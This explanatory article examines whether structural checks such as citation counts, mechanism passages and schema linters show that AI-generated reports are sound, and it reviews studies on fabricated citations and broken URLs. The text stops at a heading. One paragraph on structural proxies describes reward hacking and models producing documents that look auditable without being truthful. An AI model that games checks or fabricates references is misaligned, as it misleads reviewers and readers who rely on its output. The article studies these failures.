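# Do references and stated mechanisms show that an AI-generated research document is sound?

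## What structural checks count, and what readers want to know

Structural checks are automatic tests of a document's form. A program looks for features such as citations, headings or completed fields, and the people who run it take those features as signs of quality. Such checks are older than large language models, the programs behind today's AI chatbots. They matter more now that these models write research reports, literature reviews and encyclopedia articles faster than people can check them. Two of the features are references and stated mechanisms, meaning passages that explain how or why something works. A careful human author supplies both, and a machine can find both without understanding the subject. Neither guarantees a correct document. Take this invented paragraph:

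> Harlan and Voss (2019) showed that rock salt clears ice from roads by giving off heat as it dissolves. It therefore works in any winter weather, and a road crew need only spread more as the temperature drops.

The paragraph has a reference and a mechanism, so a program that searches for either would pass it. But Harlan and Voss are fictitious, and the mechanism is wrong. Rock salt is sodium chloride, which absorbs a little heat as it dissolves; it clears ice because salty water freezes at a lower temperature than fresh water. Calcium chloride, another road salt, does give off heat, so a real paper about calcium chloride could easily be cited here, but it would still not support the sentence. The advice about weather is also wrong, because rock salt cannot melt ice below about −21 °C. Even if these errors were corrected, a road crew could not work from the paragraph, because it doesn't say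 how much salt to spread. Its claim that rock salt clears ice from roads is true in ordinary winter weather.

### The documents and their features

A *generated document* is a report, review, article or structured record that a language model has written, wholly or mostly, to convey knowledge. Many of the reports come from *deep research agents*, language-model systems that search many sources and write a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the loop they share, in which an agent breaks a question into smaller queries, retrieves and reads sources, updates its notes, and repeats until it has enough to write from. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates their reports on grounding in the collected pages, consistency across sources and completeness for the task, and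 says a good report must meet all three.

*Knows* (Yu and Wang, 2026) proposes a small, structured data file to accompany a research paper. The file lists the paper's claims, its evidence and the relations between them, so that other AI systems can use the paper without reading all of it.

A *structural proxy* is a feature of a document's form that a program can detect without judging the content, and that someone uses as a sign of quality. *Reference presence* is whether, or how often, a document contains citations, whatever they point to. *Mechanism presence* is whether it contains a passage or field that explains how or why something works, even if the explanation is wrong. These terms are descriptive and have no standard formula, so two teams that both report on references may have measured different things, such as whether there are any citations, the number of distinct works cited,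 or the share of paragraphs with a citation.

The simplest way to detect such a feature is pattern matching. The AI company Anthropic describes a basic version in its developer documentation, which checks whether the output contains a key phrase. A check for references might search for a surname followed by a year in brackets, and a check for mechanisms might search for the word "because" or a heading such as "How it works".

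A schema does the same job for a structured record. It lists the fields a record must have and the values each may hold, and a program called a linter checks the record against that list. In Yu and Wang's format, every piece of evidence needs an identifier, a type and a summary, and every statement needs a type, such as claim, method or limitation. A designer who wanted explanations could add a required "mechanism" field, but any text would ordinarily satisfy it.

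A team can also use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge can recognise an explanation that contains none of the expected words. But its instructions may still set a *presence-based criterion*, a grading item that a text satisfies by containing something, with no check that it is true. An example is "The report explains how the treatment works".

### Two published counts

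In *ConvergeWriter*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five systems that write long articles from Wikipedia pages, and reported the average number of documents cited per article. To measure content as well, they split each article into paragraphs, retrieved the two documents in the collection most similar to each paragraph, and had a language model decide whether either one supported the paragraph. Every system wrote on the same 60 topics, once with a smaller version of the Qwen3 language model and once with a larger version set to reason before answering.

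| System | Documents cited, smaller model | Paragraphs supported, smaller model | Documents cited, larger model | Paragraphs supported, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvergeWriter | 9.08 | 80.14% | 7.98 | 70.51% |
| OmniThink | 6.03 | 53.88% | 9.52 | 43.22% |
| STORM | 4.97 | 24.91% | 7.95 | 35.84% |
| Direct RAG | 4.27 | 36.67% | 8.67 | 61.96% |
| Two-Stage RAG | 3.63 | 7.12% | 3.54 | 2.08% |

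With the smaller model, the citation count is a fair guide to support. The system that cited most had the most support, the one that cited least had the least, and only STORM and Direct RAG were out of order. With the larger model, the count is a poor guide among the systems that cited most. OmniThink cited the most documents but had support for well under half of its paragraphs, while STORM and ConvergeWriter cited almost the same number and differed in support by a factor of two. Article length is probably part of the reason, because the count isn't adjusted for it. OmniThink's articles were nearly four times as long as Direct RAG's, which cited almost as many documents.

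The judging model assessed support using the most similar documents in the collection, which were not necessarily the ones the paragraph cited, so a paragraph rated as supported may still have the wrong citation.

The other example concerns pointers inside structured records. *Do Agents Need a New Kind of Paper?* (2026) introduces SPRA, a format that breaks a paper into typed units, such as problems, measures and findings, and typed relations between them. In a sample of 9,849 papers, 95.0% of 214,239 units had a filled-in source field. The paper's 97.1% figure for relations is the share that connect to a unit at both ends, not the share with a source pointer. Of those 106,439 connected relations, 102,024 (about 96%) had a source pointer.

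The paper describes its two headline rates as measures of "addressability and connectivity", meaning whether there is an address to follow and whether the links connect. It used other tests for content. In one, the language model GPT-4.1 compared SPRA records with public annotations of the same papers. The records scored 4.998 out of 5 for traceable evidence and 3.890 for coverage of the facts about each paper's contribution.

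### Five separate questions

Someone who means to rely on a document has several things to find out, and a citation count settles only the easiest of them.

| Question | Term | Answer for the rock-salt paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Is a reference present? | Reference presence | Yes |
| Does the source exist? | Reference existence | No |
| Does the source support the claim? | Source support | No, since there is no source |
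| Is the claim true? | Factual correctness | Only that rock salt clears ice |
| Does the document contain enough? | Semantic sufficiency | No, the amount of salt is missing |

*Reference existence* means that the cited work is real and that the identifier or link leads to it. *Source support* means that the work states what the citing sentence attributes to it. The usual unit for checking support is the *claim–citation pair*, which is one statement and one source cited for it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a report can score well on reference-based quality even when individual citations cannot be verified.

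An evaluation in *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) keeps existence and support apart. A language model extracted properties of hardware from technical documents and returned a supporting passage with each one. A program first tested by exact string matching whether the passage occurred in the input at all; if not, the property counted as unfaithful. An LLM judge then decided whether the passage supported the property. The final score is

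F = N_faithful / N_total,

the number of properties with a valid and supporting passage divided by the number of all properties extracted. String matching alone would have passed a genuine passage about the wrong component.

*Factual correctness* is separate from support, because a source can be wrong or out of date, and a true sentence may have no citation. A claim can also be wrong even when each figure in it matches its source. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives an invented example in which an AI agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics test, up from a baseline of 52.3. Both numbers match the logs, but the baseline came from a different version of the test data, so the reported gain of 5.8 points is meaningless. A reviewer who reruns the new method will get 58.1 again and may not notice the problem with the baseline.

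*Semantic sufficiency* is whether the document contains enough correct content, with its conditions and limits, for a stated use. The definition has to include the use because a paragraph that is sufficient for a curious reader may be useless to a road crew. Yu and Wang saw the difference between passing structural checks and semantic sufficiency when they had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus and the cheaper Claude Haiku, write records of papers and revise them with feedback from the linter. In a trial on five papers, every record from both models passed the linter. When an AI system then answered questions from the records of 20 papers, it got 88.6% right from the Opus records and 64.3% from Haiku's, or 72.9% when Haiku wrote more statements per paper. On the longest text, a 1943 work of 198,000 words, it scored 80% from the Opus record and zero from Haiku's.

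*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fact-checking isolated claims cannot establish whether the whole document preserves the organisation of a field. A literature review could contain only true sentences and still leave out the main line of research.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, developed in psychology, education and political science, distinguishes reliability from validity. A measure is *reliable* if it gives consistent results when repeated, and *valid* if those results reflect what the user wants to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to poor reliability and systematic error to poor validity. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Likewise, a citation counter gives consistent results, but they may not reflect whether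 a document is sound.

A program that counts citations is extremely reliable because it returns the same number every time it runs on the same text. If its search pattern identifies citations correctly, it is also a valid measure of how many citations a document contains. Using that count to measure whether the document is correct requires separate evidence, which repeatability doesn't provide. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that validity, meaning whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure, has received little attention in AI evaluation.

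Yu and Wang tested their linter on records of 15 papers that they had deliberately damaged. When they removed a stated limitation, the linter flagged all 15 records. It flagged none of the 10 records in which they were able to change a number to a wrong one, and none of the 8 in which they raised the stated level of confidence. It missed these changes because the wrong number was still a number and the higher confidence level was still a permitted value. It caught the missing limitations only because other entries still pointed to them. If a record's author had never mentioned the limitation, there would be no broken pointers and the record would presumably pass.

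Unlike structural checks, LLM judges can take meaning into account, but their verdicts may vary from run to run. Their validity is also in question. Chehbouni and colleagues review evidence that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Researchers usually defend judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings, but those ratings are often inconsistent.

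### The case for structural proxies

Structural checks are still worth running. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes grading by code as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. It describes human grading as the gold standard, but slow and expensive. Structural checks also don't require an expert. A program can count the citations in a treatise on soil mechanics, and it can do the same for a million documents overnight.

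A failed structural check is often useful to know about. A finding without a source pointer gives readers no reference to follow when checking it, so the SPRA paper treats pointers as a prerequisite for inspecting claims. Yu and Wang recommend that AI systems refuse any record that fails the structural test. Some mechanical checks can also catch substantive errors if their designer has chosen the right fields to compare. In Qian and Ge's example, comparing the recorded test versions exposes the false gain in about three seconds, while rerunning the experiment takes about 40 minutes of computing.

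Wikipedia provides the most encouraging precedent. Wikimedia's *ORES* scoring service includes a model trained to reproduce the quality ratings that volunteer editors give to articles. The model uses structural features, such as the number of sections and references and whether the article has an infobox. It does not evaluate the writing or detect a slanted tone. Wikimedia still reports that it works very well in practice, because many of these features seem to correlate strongly with good writing. Wiki Education's *Visualizing article history with Structural Completeness* (2016) applied the scores to student editors' articles and found that even small changes in score reflected meaningful changes in the article. It also acknowledges that the scores leave out intellectual content.

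That correlation exists because a volunteer who adds thirty references to an article has usually read some of them and has probably fixed other things along the way. A language model can produce references and headings without reading the sources. The central difficulty for Qian and Ge is that the system under review also produces the citations and records that reviewers use to check it, so even a cooperative system may produce documents that "look auditable without becoming more truthful". Training can make this worse through *reward hacking*, in which a model scores higher on the measured objective while doing worse on the goal that objective is meant to measure. How much a passed check should count therefore depends on how often unsound documents also pass it.

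## How much a passed check tells you

The *likelihood ratio* turns that dependence into a number. For a passed check, it is the share of sound documents that pass divided by the share of unsound documents that pass:

LR(pass) = P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

If sound and unsound documents pass equally often, the ratio of their pass rates is 1 and a pass is no evidence of soundness. The further this ratio rises above 1, the more a pass counts in a document's favour. A failed check has its own ratio, calculated from the failure rates, and a failure counts against a document when that ratio is below 1.

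Doctors use the same ratio for diagnostic tests. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, point out that the usual accuracy figures answer the wrong question. They give the chance of a positive test in someone who has the condition, while a patient with a positive test wants to know the chance of having the condition. That chance also depends on how common the condition is. The likelihood ratio connects the two:

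odds after the check = odds before the check × LR

For documents, the odds are the chance that a document is sound divided by the chance that it is not.

### An invented example

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 generated reports, and 700 of them are sound, meaning correct and sufficient for their purpose. References appear in 98% of the sound reports and 95% of the unsound ones. These figures are invented.

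| | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| With references | 686 | 285 | 70.6% |
| Without references | 14 | 15 | 48% |

The ratio for a pass is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03. It raises the odds from 2.33 to 2.41, which increases the chance of soundness from 70% to 70.6%. The ratio for a failure is 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4, and it lowers the chance to 48%.

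The three-point difference between the two kinds of report is small relative to pass rates of 98% and 95%, but large relative to failure rates of 2% and 5%. Missing references can therefore be informative even though their presence is not. However, only 29 of the 1,000 reports lack references, and the organisation learns little from the check about the other 971.

Suppose a second check passes 90% of the sound reports and 30% of the unsound ones, a ratio of 3. It then passes 630 sound reports and 90 unsound ones, so a pass raises the chance that a report is sound to 87.5%, and a failure lowers it to 25%.

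The second check is better because most unsound reports fail it, even though sound reports pass it less often than they pass the reference check. At most 100% of sound reports can pass a check, so the ratio for a pass can't exceed 1 divided by the pass rate of unsound reports. For the reference check, that limit is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. Even if every sound report had references, a pass would raise the chance that a report is sound to only 71%.

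Baeyens and colleagues describe a real test with the same ratio, the O'Brien test, which is a physical examination for a tear in the cartilage of the shoulder socket. Its ratio for a positive result is 1.03. If 26% of patients have a tear, a positive result raises the chance to 27% and a negative result lowers it to 25%, so here a negative result is uninformative too. How much a failed check tells you has to be measured separately for each one.

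A negative result on a sensitive test does not always rule a disease out, although medical students learn a rule of thumb that it does. Among the invented reports, 98% of the sound ones have references. The rule would therefore class all 29 reports without references as unsound, but 14 of them are sound. Baeyens and colleagues advise against the rule because it leaves out how the test performs on healthy people and how common the disease is.

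As a rough scale, they count a positive ratio above 10 as strong evidence, 5 to 10 as moderate and 2 to 5 as weak. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* describes a ratio between 1 and 2 as a minimal increase in likelihood. By these standards, passing even the second invented check is weak evidence that a report is sound.

### The ratio depends on who wrote the document

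A likelihood ratio can still hold in a group where the condition is more or less common, but it may not hold in one with different kinds of cases. Baeyens and colleagues note that shoulder tests look better in studies where surgeons have already selected the patients. A change of author can have a similar effect on checks of documents.

*A Wikipedia Literature Review* (2011) describes an attempt to use word count alone to predict which articles had "featured" status, Wikipedia's mark for its best work. A cutoff of 1,830 words was 96% accurate. Like the features behind Wikimedia's quality scores, length was a sign of effort because people wrote the articles.

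Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured such a change for writing style. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and used a detection program to find abstracts that showed signs of language model use. For preprints posted since 2023, they examined how the complexity of the writing, based on sentence length and syllables per word, was related to whether the paper had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

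More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of a language model, but a lower chance among papers with them. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The detector of language-model use is imperfect, the study is observational, and publication is a rough measure of quality. Even so, a check that rewarded complex prose would have favoured the weaker papers in the machine-assisted group.

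### When nearly everything passes

A check stops discriminating when almost every document passes it. AI researchers know the problem from benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of reliable discriminative power among the top-performing models. They calculate it as

S = exp(−R²),

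where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. S approaches 1 as the gap becomes small compared with the uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation.

Citation presence has reached that point for commercial models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports. The 11 commercial models produced valid citations for 83% to 100% of the questions and the three open-source models for 17% to 40%, so the check separates the two groups. But five commercial models scored exactly 100%, which makes the gap in Akhtar and colleagues' formula zero and puts S at its maximum of 1. Only 39% to 59% of those five models' citations passed a check against the source.

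Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation on a valid benchmark can mean that models have solved the task. The commercial models have largely solved the task of putting citations into a report, but that is a smaller achievement than writing a sound report.

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, ran five AI systems that carry out experiments and write papers about them. All 75 runs ended in a complete paper, although 16 needed a retry after technical failures. Checking for a complete paper would therefore not have helped distinguish sound work from unsound work (a likelihood ratio of 1). When the team reran the submitted code, they reproduced the reported score in 42 of the 60 papers they could test this way. The paper's description of its method matched its code in 34 of 60 papers, excluding those from one system that adapted poorly to the tasks. An automated reviewer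 gave all five systems higher average marks for clarity (2.5 to 3.1 out of 4) than for soundness (1.1 to 2.3).

Published data on structured records are sufficient to estimate the ratio. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared 5,000 records per model with known answers. They report the share of records that passed the schema and the share that were correct in every field. A fully correct record must pass, so subtracting the second share from the first gives the share that passed with at least one error, which can then be used to calculate the ratio.

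| Model | Passed the schema | Fully correct | Fully correct among those that passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 1.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 1.29 |

The ratios are approximate because the published averages give harder records more weight. They also somewhat understate the models' accuracy, since "USA" counts as an error when the expected answer is "United States". Even so, the check is most useful for GPT-OSS-20B, which fails it most often, and useless for GPT-5.4, which almost never fails it. A record that breaks the schema cannot be fully correct, so a failure is conclusive for all three models.

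One of Singh and colleagues' examples comes from the transcript of a meeting about a new product. The participants had put the target market at 15 to 35 years old, but a model recorded "25 to 35". The record passed the check because the field was present and had the right type.

The pass rate can also rise without the content improving much. When the team forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to follow the schema as it wrote, its pass rate on 115 meeting transcripts rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, but the share of correct values rose only from 23.7% to 27.0%. The benchmark's makers included their own model in the comparison, but it shows the same gap between valid and correct records. *LLMStructBench* (2026) also scores validity and correctness separately, and Singh and colleagues report that it found errors of meaning in structurally valid output.

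### Why a linter misses wrong numbers

Yu and Wang's trial with damaged records, in which their linter flagged every removed limitation but no wrong number or inflated confidence level, is easier to understand from the checks themselves. There are seven:

1. The record matches the schema.
2. Every internal pointer leads to an existing entry.
3. No two entries share an identifier.
4. Each identifier has the right prefix for its type, such as "stmt:" for a statement.
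5. Each relation between entries is of a permitted kind.
6. The paper and other listed works are discoverable.
7. Web links respond (this check is optional).

Only the first check examines numbers and confidence levels, and it tests a value's form, not its accuracy. The second check catches a removed limitation by finding pointers to it that remain in the document.

Yu and Wang's example of a minimal valid record has empty lists for statements and evidence, so a record can pass without reporting any findings from the paper.

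The trial's small samples matter less than usual, because the linter follows fixed rules and would treat another wrong number of the same kind the same way. The larger limitation is that Yu and Wang planted the errors themselves, so the trial gives a detection rate for each type of error but doesn't show how often each type occurs in real records.

The likelihood ratio depends on that mixture. If all sound records pass and a fraction *m* of unsound records have damage that the linter can detect, then

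LR(pass) = 1 / (1 − *m*).

The ratio is 1.11 if a tenth of unsound records have such damage, and 2 if half do. Yu and Wang found one naturally occurring error of the kind the linter misses, in a hand-curated record with mixed-up values from a paper on training models with privacy protection. Their software still treats a structurally well-formed record as authoritative about its content.

### Valid records with unequal content

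A pass was even weaker evidence of soundness for the records that Claude Opus and Claude Haiku wrote, because both models had used the linter's feedback to revise them. When a writer can keep revising until the work passes a check, a pass mostly shows that the revision finished.

Counting entries would not have distinguished the two models either. In the five-paper trial, Haiku's records averaged 8.0 statements, 4.4 pieces of evidence and 15.0 relations, against 7.0, 4.2 and 15.6 for Opus. The content also seemed equally good in a test on five papers, where 100% of questions were answered correctly from both sets of records. The gap of 88.6% to 64.3% appeared when Yu and Wang extended the test to 20 papers, and was concentrated in complex ones. The two models' records did equally well on short papers by Einstein and by Watson and Crick.

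The size of the gap is uncertain. Opus also wrote the benchmark questions, which may favour records that cover what Opus treats as important in a paper. All 20 works are classics, so the result may not hold for recent papers with code and supplementary material. Yu and Wang designed the format, which now has a public hub with more than ten thousand indexed publications, so they have an interest in its success. Their findings about the linter's failures are more credible because they run against that interest.

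Failing the linter was associated with poor content. Four models from other developers wrote records in a single attempt, without feedback, and in the five-paper trial only 2 of their 20 records passed. Even with Opus reading the records, accuracy was between 23% and 50%. The difference can't all be attributed to what the linter measures, since these models were different and had no chance to revise. But the result fits the invented example, where a failure is more informative than a pass.

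Some valid records gave poor results because they contained too little information. Most had about seven statements, however complex the paper was. For eight papers with poor results, Yu and Wang made denser records with 15 to 25 statements. On Claude Shannon's founding paper of information theory, accuracy rose from 20% to 80% for mid-sized reading models and from 20% to 60% for the strongest. On Kurt Gödel's paper, it reached 100% for models of every size. The smallest models sometimes gained nothing or did worse, which suggests that they could not use the extra material.

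The team wrote the new statements to cover questions that the old records could not answer, so these gains are partly by design. The experiment is good evidence that missing content caused the failures, but weaker evidence that adding statements helps in general. In a separate test, Haiku's denser records closed about a third of the gap with Opus. The linter could easily require a minimum number of statements, but Haiku's denser records could meet that minimum and still leave out much of what Opus captured.

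Another experiment measured how much each part of a record contributes. With complete records of 15 papers, four reading models averaged 59%, the same as with the papers themselves, while processing 55% less text. Without the relations between entries, the models still averaged 58%. Several of the linter's checks protect these relations, which barely affected the scores and are mainly useful for tracing an answer back to its evidence.

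Yu and Wang tested that use by having four models write reviews of papers. The models attached identifiers to 64% to 91% of the weaknesses they listed when working from the records, and to none when working from the papers. But the instructions asked for identifiers only with the records, which Yu and Wang acknowledge explains part of the difference. On the three papers with known weaknesses, the reviews based on records found no more of those weaknesses than the reviews based on papers, and for three of the four models they found fewer.

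## Whether the cited source exists

The rock-salt paragraph passes a search for references because the program never looks for Harlan and Voss outside the document. An existence check searches for the cited source in publication registries, search indexes and web archives. Like a citation count, it needs no knowledge of the subject. The steps below combine two procedures. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) provides the one for publications, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the one for web links.

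1. Extract each reference, including its title, authors and any identifier or link.
2. Look up the DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for a work, and compare the registered title with the cited one. Do the same for an identifier from the preprint server arXiv.
3. If neither confirms the reference, search for it in indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex.
4. If the reference is a web link, request the page. If it doesn't load, look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive.
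5. Decide on an outcome.

| Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Real | An identifier or a search leads to the cited work |
| Real, with wrong metadata | The work exists, but the reference gives a wrong identifier, author, title or venue |
| Fabricated | Thorough searches find no such work, and its details are invented or belong to other works |
| Unverifiable | A lookup failed, or the indexes don't cover this kind of work |

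İlter's program accepts a title that is at least 85% similar to the one on record and treats 50% to 85% similarity as a partial match. It never counts a failed lookup as evidence that a work doesn't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education research, sets a similarly high bar, classing a reference as fabricated only if repeated manual searches fail to find the work and the reference contains verifiably false details.

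### Errors in checking publications

İlter had good reason to be careful. The first version of the same paper reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys about language models could not be traced, and the corrected version withdraws that figure. The original program read the references from PDF files, where spaces often disappear. When a DOI ran into the next words, the program looked up the combined text and recorded the failure as a hallucination. It also found no references in 16 of the surveys.

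Of the 939 citations that the program had labeled as phantoms, the new procedure automatically verified 652 as real works. Another 208 matched nothing in the bibliographies and were probably pieces of tables and captions. None was a fabrication. When İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files instead, 13 of 9,012 checkable references (0.14%) were fabricated. Nine of these were in papers that the original program had failed to read. No second person checked these verdicts, which İlter prepared with an AI assistant.

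Identifiers can mislead readers about whether a cited work exists. İlter found 41 real works cited with a faulty identifier, and 30 of those identifiers led to a different work. Two of the fabricated references had the correct arXiv identifier of a real paper but a false author list and an altered title. A program that only tested whether the identifier resolves would have passed both.

Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls *chimeric references*, which combine plausible details, some of them from real works, into a publication that doesn't exist. One cites a 2024 paper called "ContrastiveMix" by Lin, Chen and Liu. A real 2024 paper has that name, but it is by Do, Lee and Hwang and has a different subtitle and topic. Comparing authors worked poorly as a check. It flagged 67 references whose titles resembled a real work's but whose authors differed, and only four of them were fabricated.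 It missed other chimeric references because their titles had changed so much that the search no longer found the real work.

The result also depends on how much of a reference has to be right. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) evaluates 2,793 model-written entries in BibTeX, a common file format for references. The first author's surname was right in 90.7% of entries, but all the authors' surnames were right in 79.6%. Only about half the entries had every checkable field right.

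No index covers everything, so some real works will always look missing. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed for this when they audited 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They measured the share of references without a match before language models came into wide use, and treated only the later increase as fabrication. By August 2025, that increase had reached 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law.

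Indexes can also contain entries for works that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that came only from other papers' reference lists and matched no real publication. Their procedure accepts a title if Google Scholar shows consistent citations to it in several papers, so it could accept a fabricated title that enough authors had copied.

These difficulties affect the tools that editors and authors can download. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand. They counted 33 as problematic, including some with wrong details and some they could not verify. The last column gives the likelihood ratio calculated from their counts.

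| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 16.3 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 8.6 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 5.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.6 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 0.9 |

For the three best tools, a pass is useful evidence that a reference is sound, while a flag only cuts the odds that it is sound by about half. In the invented example of a reference-presence check, a failure was more informative than a pass. The sample is small, and RefChecker's ratio would fall to about 5 if it had missed three problematic references instead of one. Flags are also less useful when fabrication is rare. If one reference in a hundred were bad, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would flag about 50 good references for every bad one.

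### Links from commercial systems

Rao and colleagues measured how often commercial AI systems cite URLs that don't work. They took reports that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had written for DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two were deep research agents, and eight were language models with web search. A program requested every URL, then searched the Wayback Machine for those that failed. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed and the URL was out of date. Rao and colleagues classed failed URLs with no archived copy as hallucinated.

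Between 5% and 18% of each system's URLs didn't resolve, and between 3% and 13% had also never been archived. Six of the ten systems show the range:

| System | URLs | Did not resolve | Never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
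| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

About two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's agent led to pages that had once existed. Treating every dead link as a fabrication would have greatly overstated the agent's error rate.

Across the two agents combined, 10.7% of URLs had never been archived, compared with 4.8% for the search models. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' URLs, and OpenAI's agent had a lower share of never-archived URLs than six of the eight search models. So the design of the individual system seems to matter more than whether it is an agent.

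To compare fields, the team gave three newer models 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields and collected 168,021 URLs. The share that didn't resolve ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. These figures include dead links to real pages, so they may partly reflect how often websites in each field move or remove pages.

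Some websites refuse requests from programs, usually with error code 403. Between 7% and 17% of the three models' URLs returned this code, mostly from academic publishers. Rao and colleagues did not count these URLs as broken. When they opened a sample of 383 in an automated browser, only one was dead. However, most of the others showed a paywall or a blocking page, which proves that the website works but not that the article exists.

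Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds. The rates could also be too high, because the Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages.

The team then gave the three newer models a link checker, urlhealth, to use while answering 435 of the questions. A model could test its links, replace the bad ones and test again. The share of URLs that didn't resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5% still didn't resolve, because the model kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected. Even for the stronger models, the checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the URLs. It also tests only whether a page loads, so a model can pass by replacing a dead link with a working link to an irrelevant page.

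### Academic references from memory

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten small and mid-sized models without search. The prompts covered about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Most asked for papers from memory or gave the model a list of candidates to choose from. Naser collected 69,557 citations and looked for each one in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. A citation's score against a record was

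score = 0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement,

with each part on a scale from 0 to 100. Naser counted a citation as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise. By this measure, the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was lowest in AI (26.6%) and highest in structural engineering (50.1%), where less of the literature is freely available online.

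These rates need care because of how the formula scores partial matches. A citation with a perfect title and year but entirely wrong authors scores 60 + 20 = 80 and counts as real. If the authors and year are right but a missing subtitle cuts title similarity to 50, the citation scores 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 and counts as hallucinated.

Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations with scores from 65 to 79, and it found that 71 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the overall rate from 42% to 17%. It also changes the ranking, with GPT-5-nano dropping from second to fifth. The lower figures are probably closer to the share of works that don't exist, while the higher ones also include many real works with wrong details. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider range, from 14% to 95%, across 13 models.

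Checking whether several models cite the same title is an easy extra test of whether the work exists. Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model cited had a match in the indexes, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models cited. Models tend to cite the same well-known papers but fabricate different ones, so this test would also reject many real but obscure works.

### Why search doesn't remove fabrication

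A model without search has to reconstruct a reference from its training. It may reproduce a famous paper's details exactly but fill in an obscure paper's details with plausible names and words. Search helps because it supplies the correct details, which the model then only has to copy.

But a model still has to write out the reference it copies, and it can make mistakes as it does so. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still corrupt bibliographic data while processing the search results. A model may also ignore the results and write a link from memory. Rao and colleagues suspect this of four OpenAI models with search, because the archive had no copy of any of the models' broken links. They suggest that deep research agents may blend the addresses of several pages into a new one. The researchers could not test either explanation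 without access to the systems' inner workings.

A system can rule out invented links by letting the model cite only documents from a known collection. Rao and colleagues propose a similar restriction for web search, where a model could cite only pages it had visited.

Newer models may make fewer mistakes. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checks the references that AI systems suggested for physics projects. GPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini produced 399 references with mismatched details but a working link to the real paper. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 suggested 44 papers, including 40 that a human expert had not chosen, and all 40 had perfect references. That result comes from a single project, but it suggests that error rates for 2025 models are a poor guide to those of the best current models.

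### The reference list as a whole

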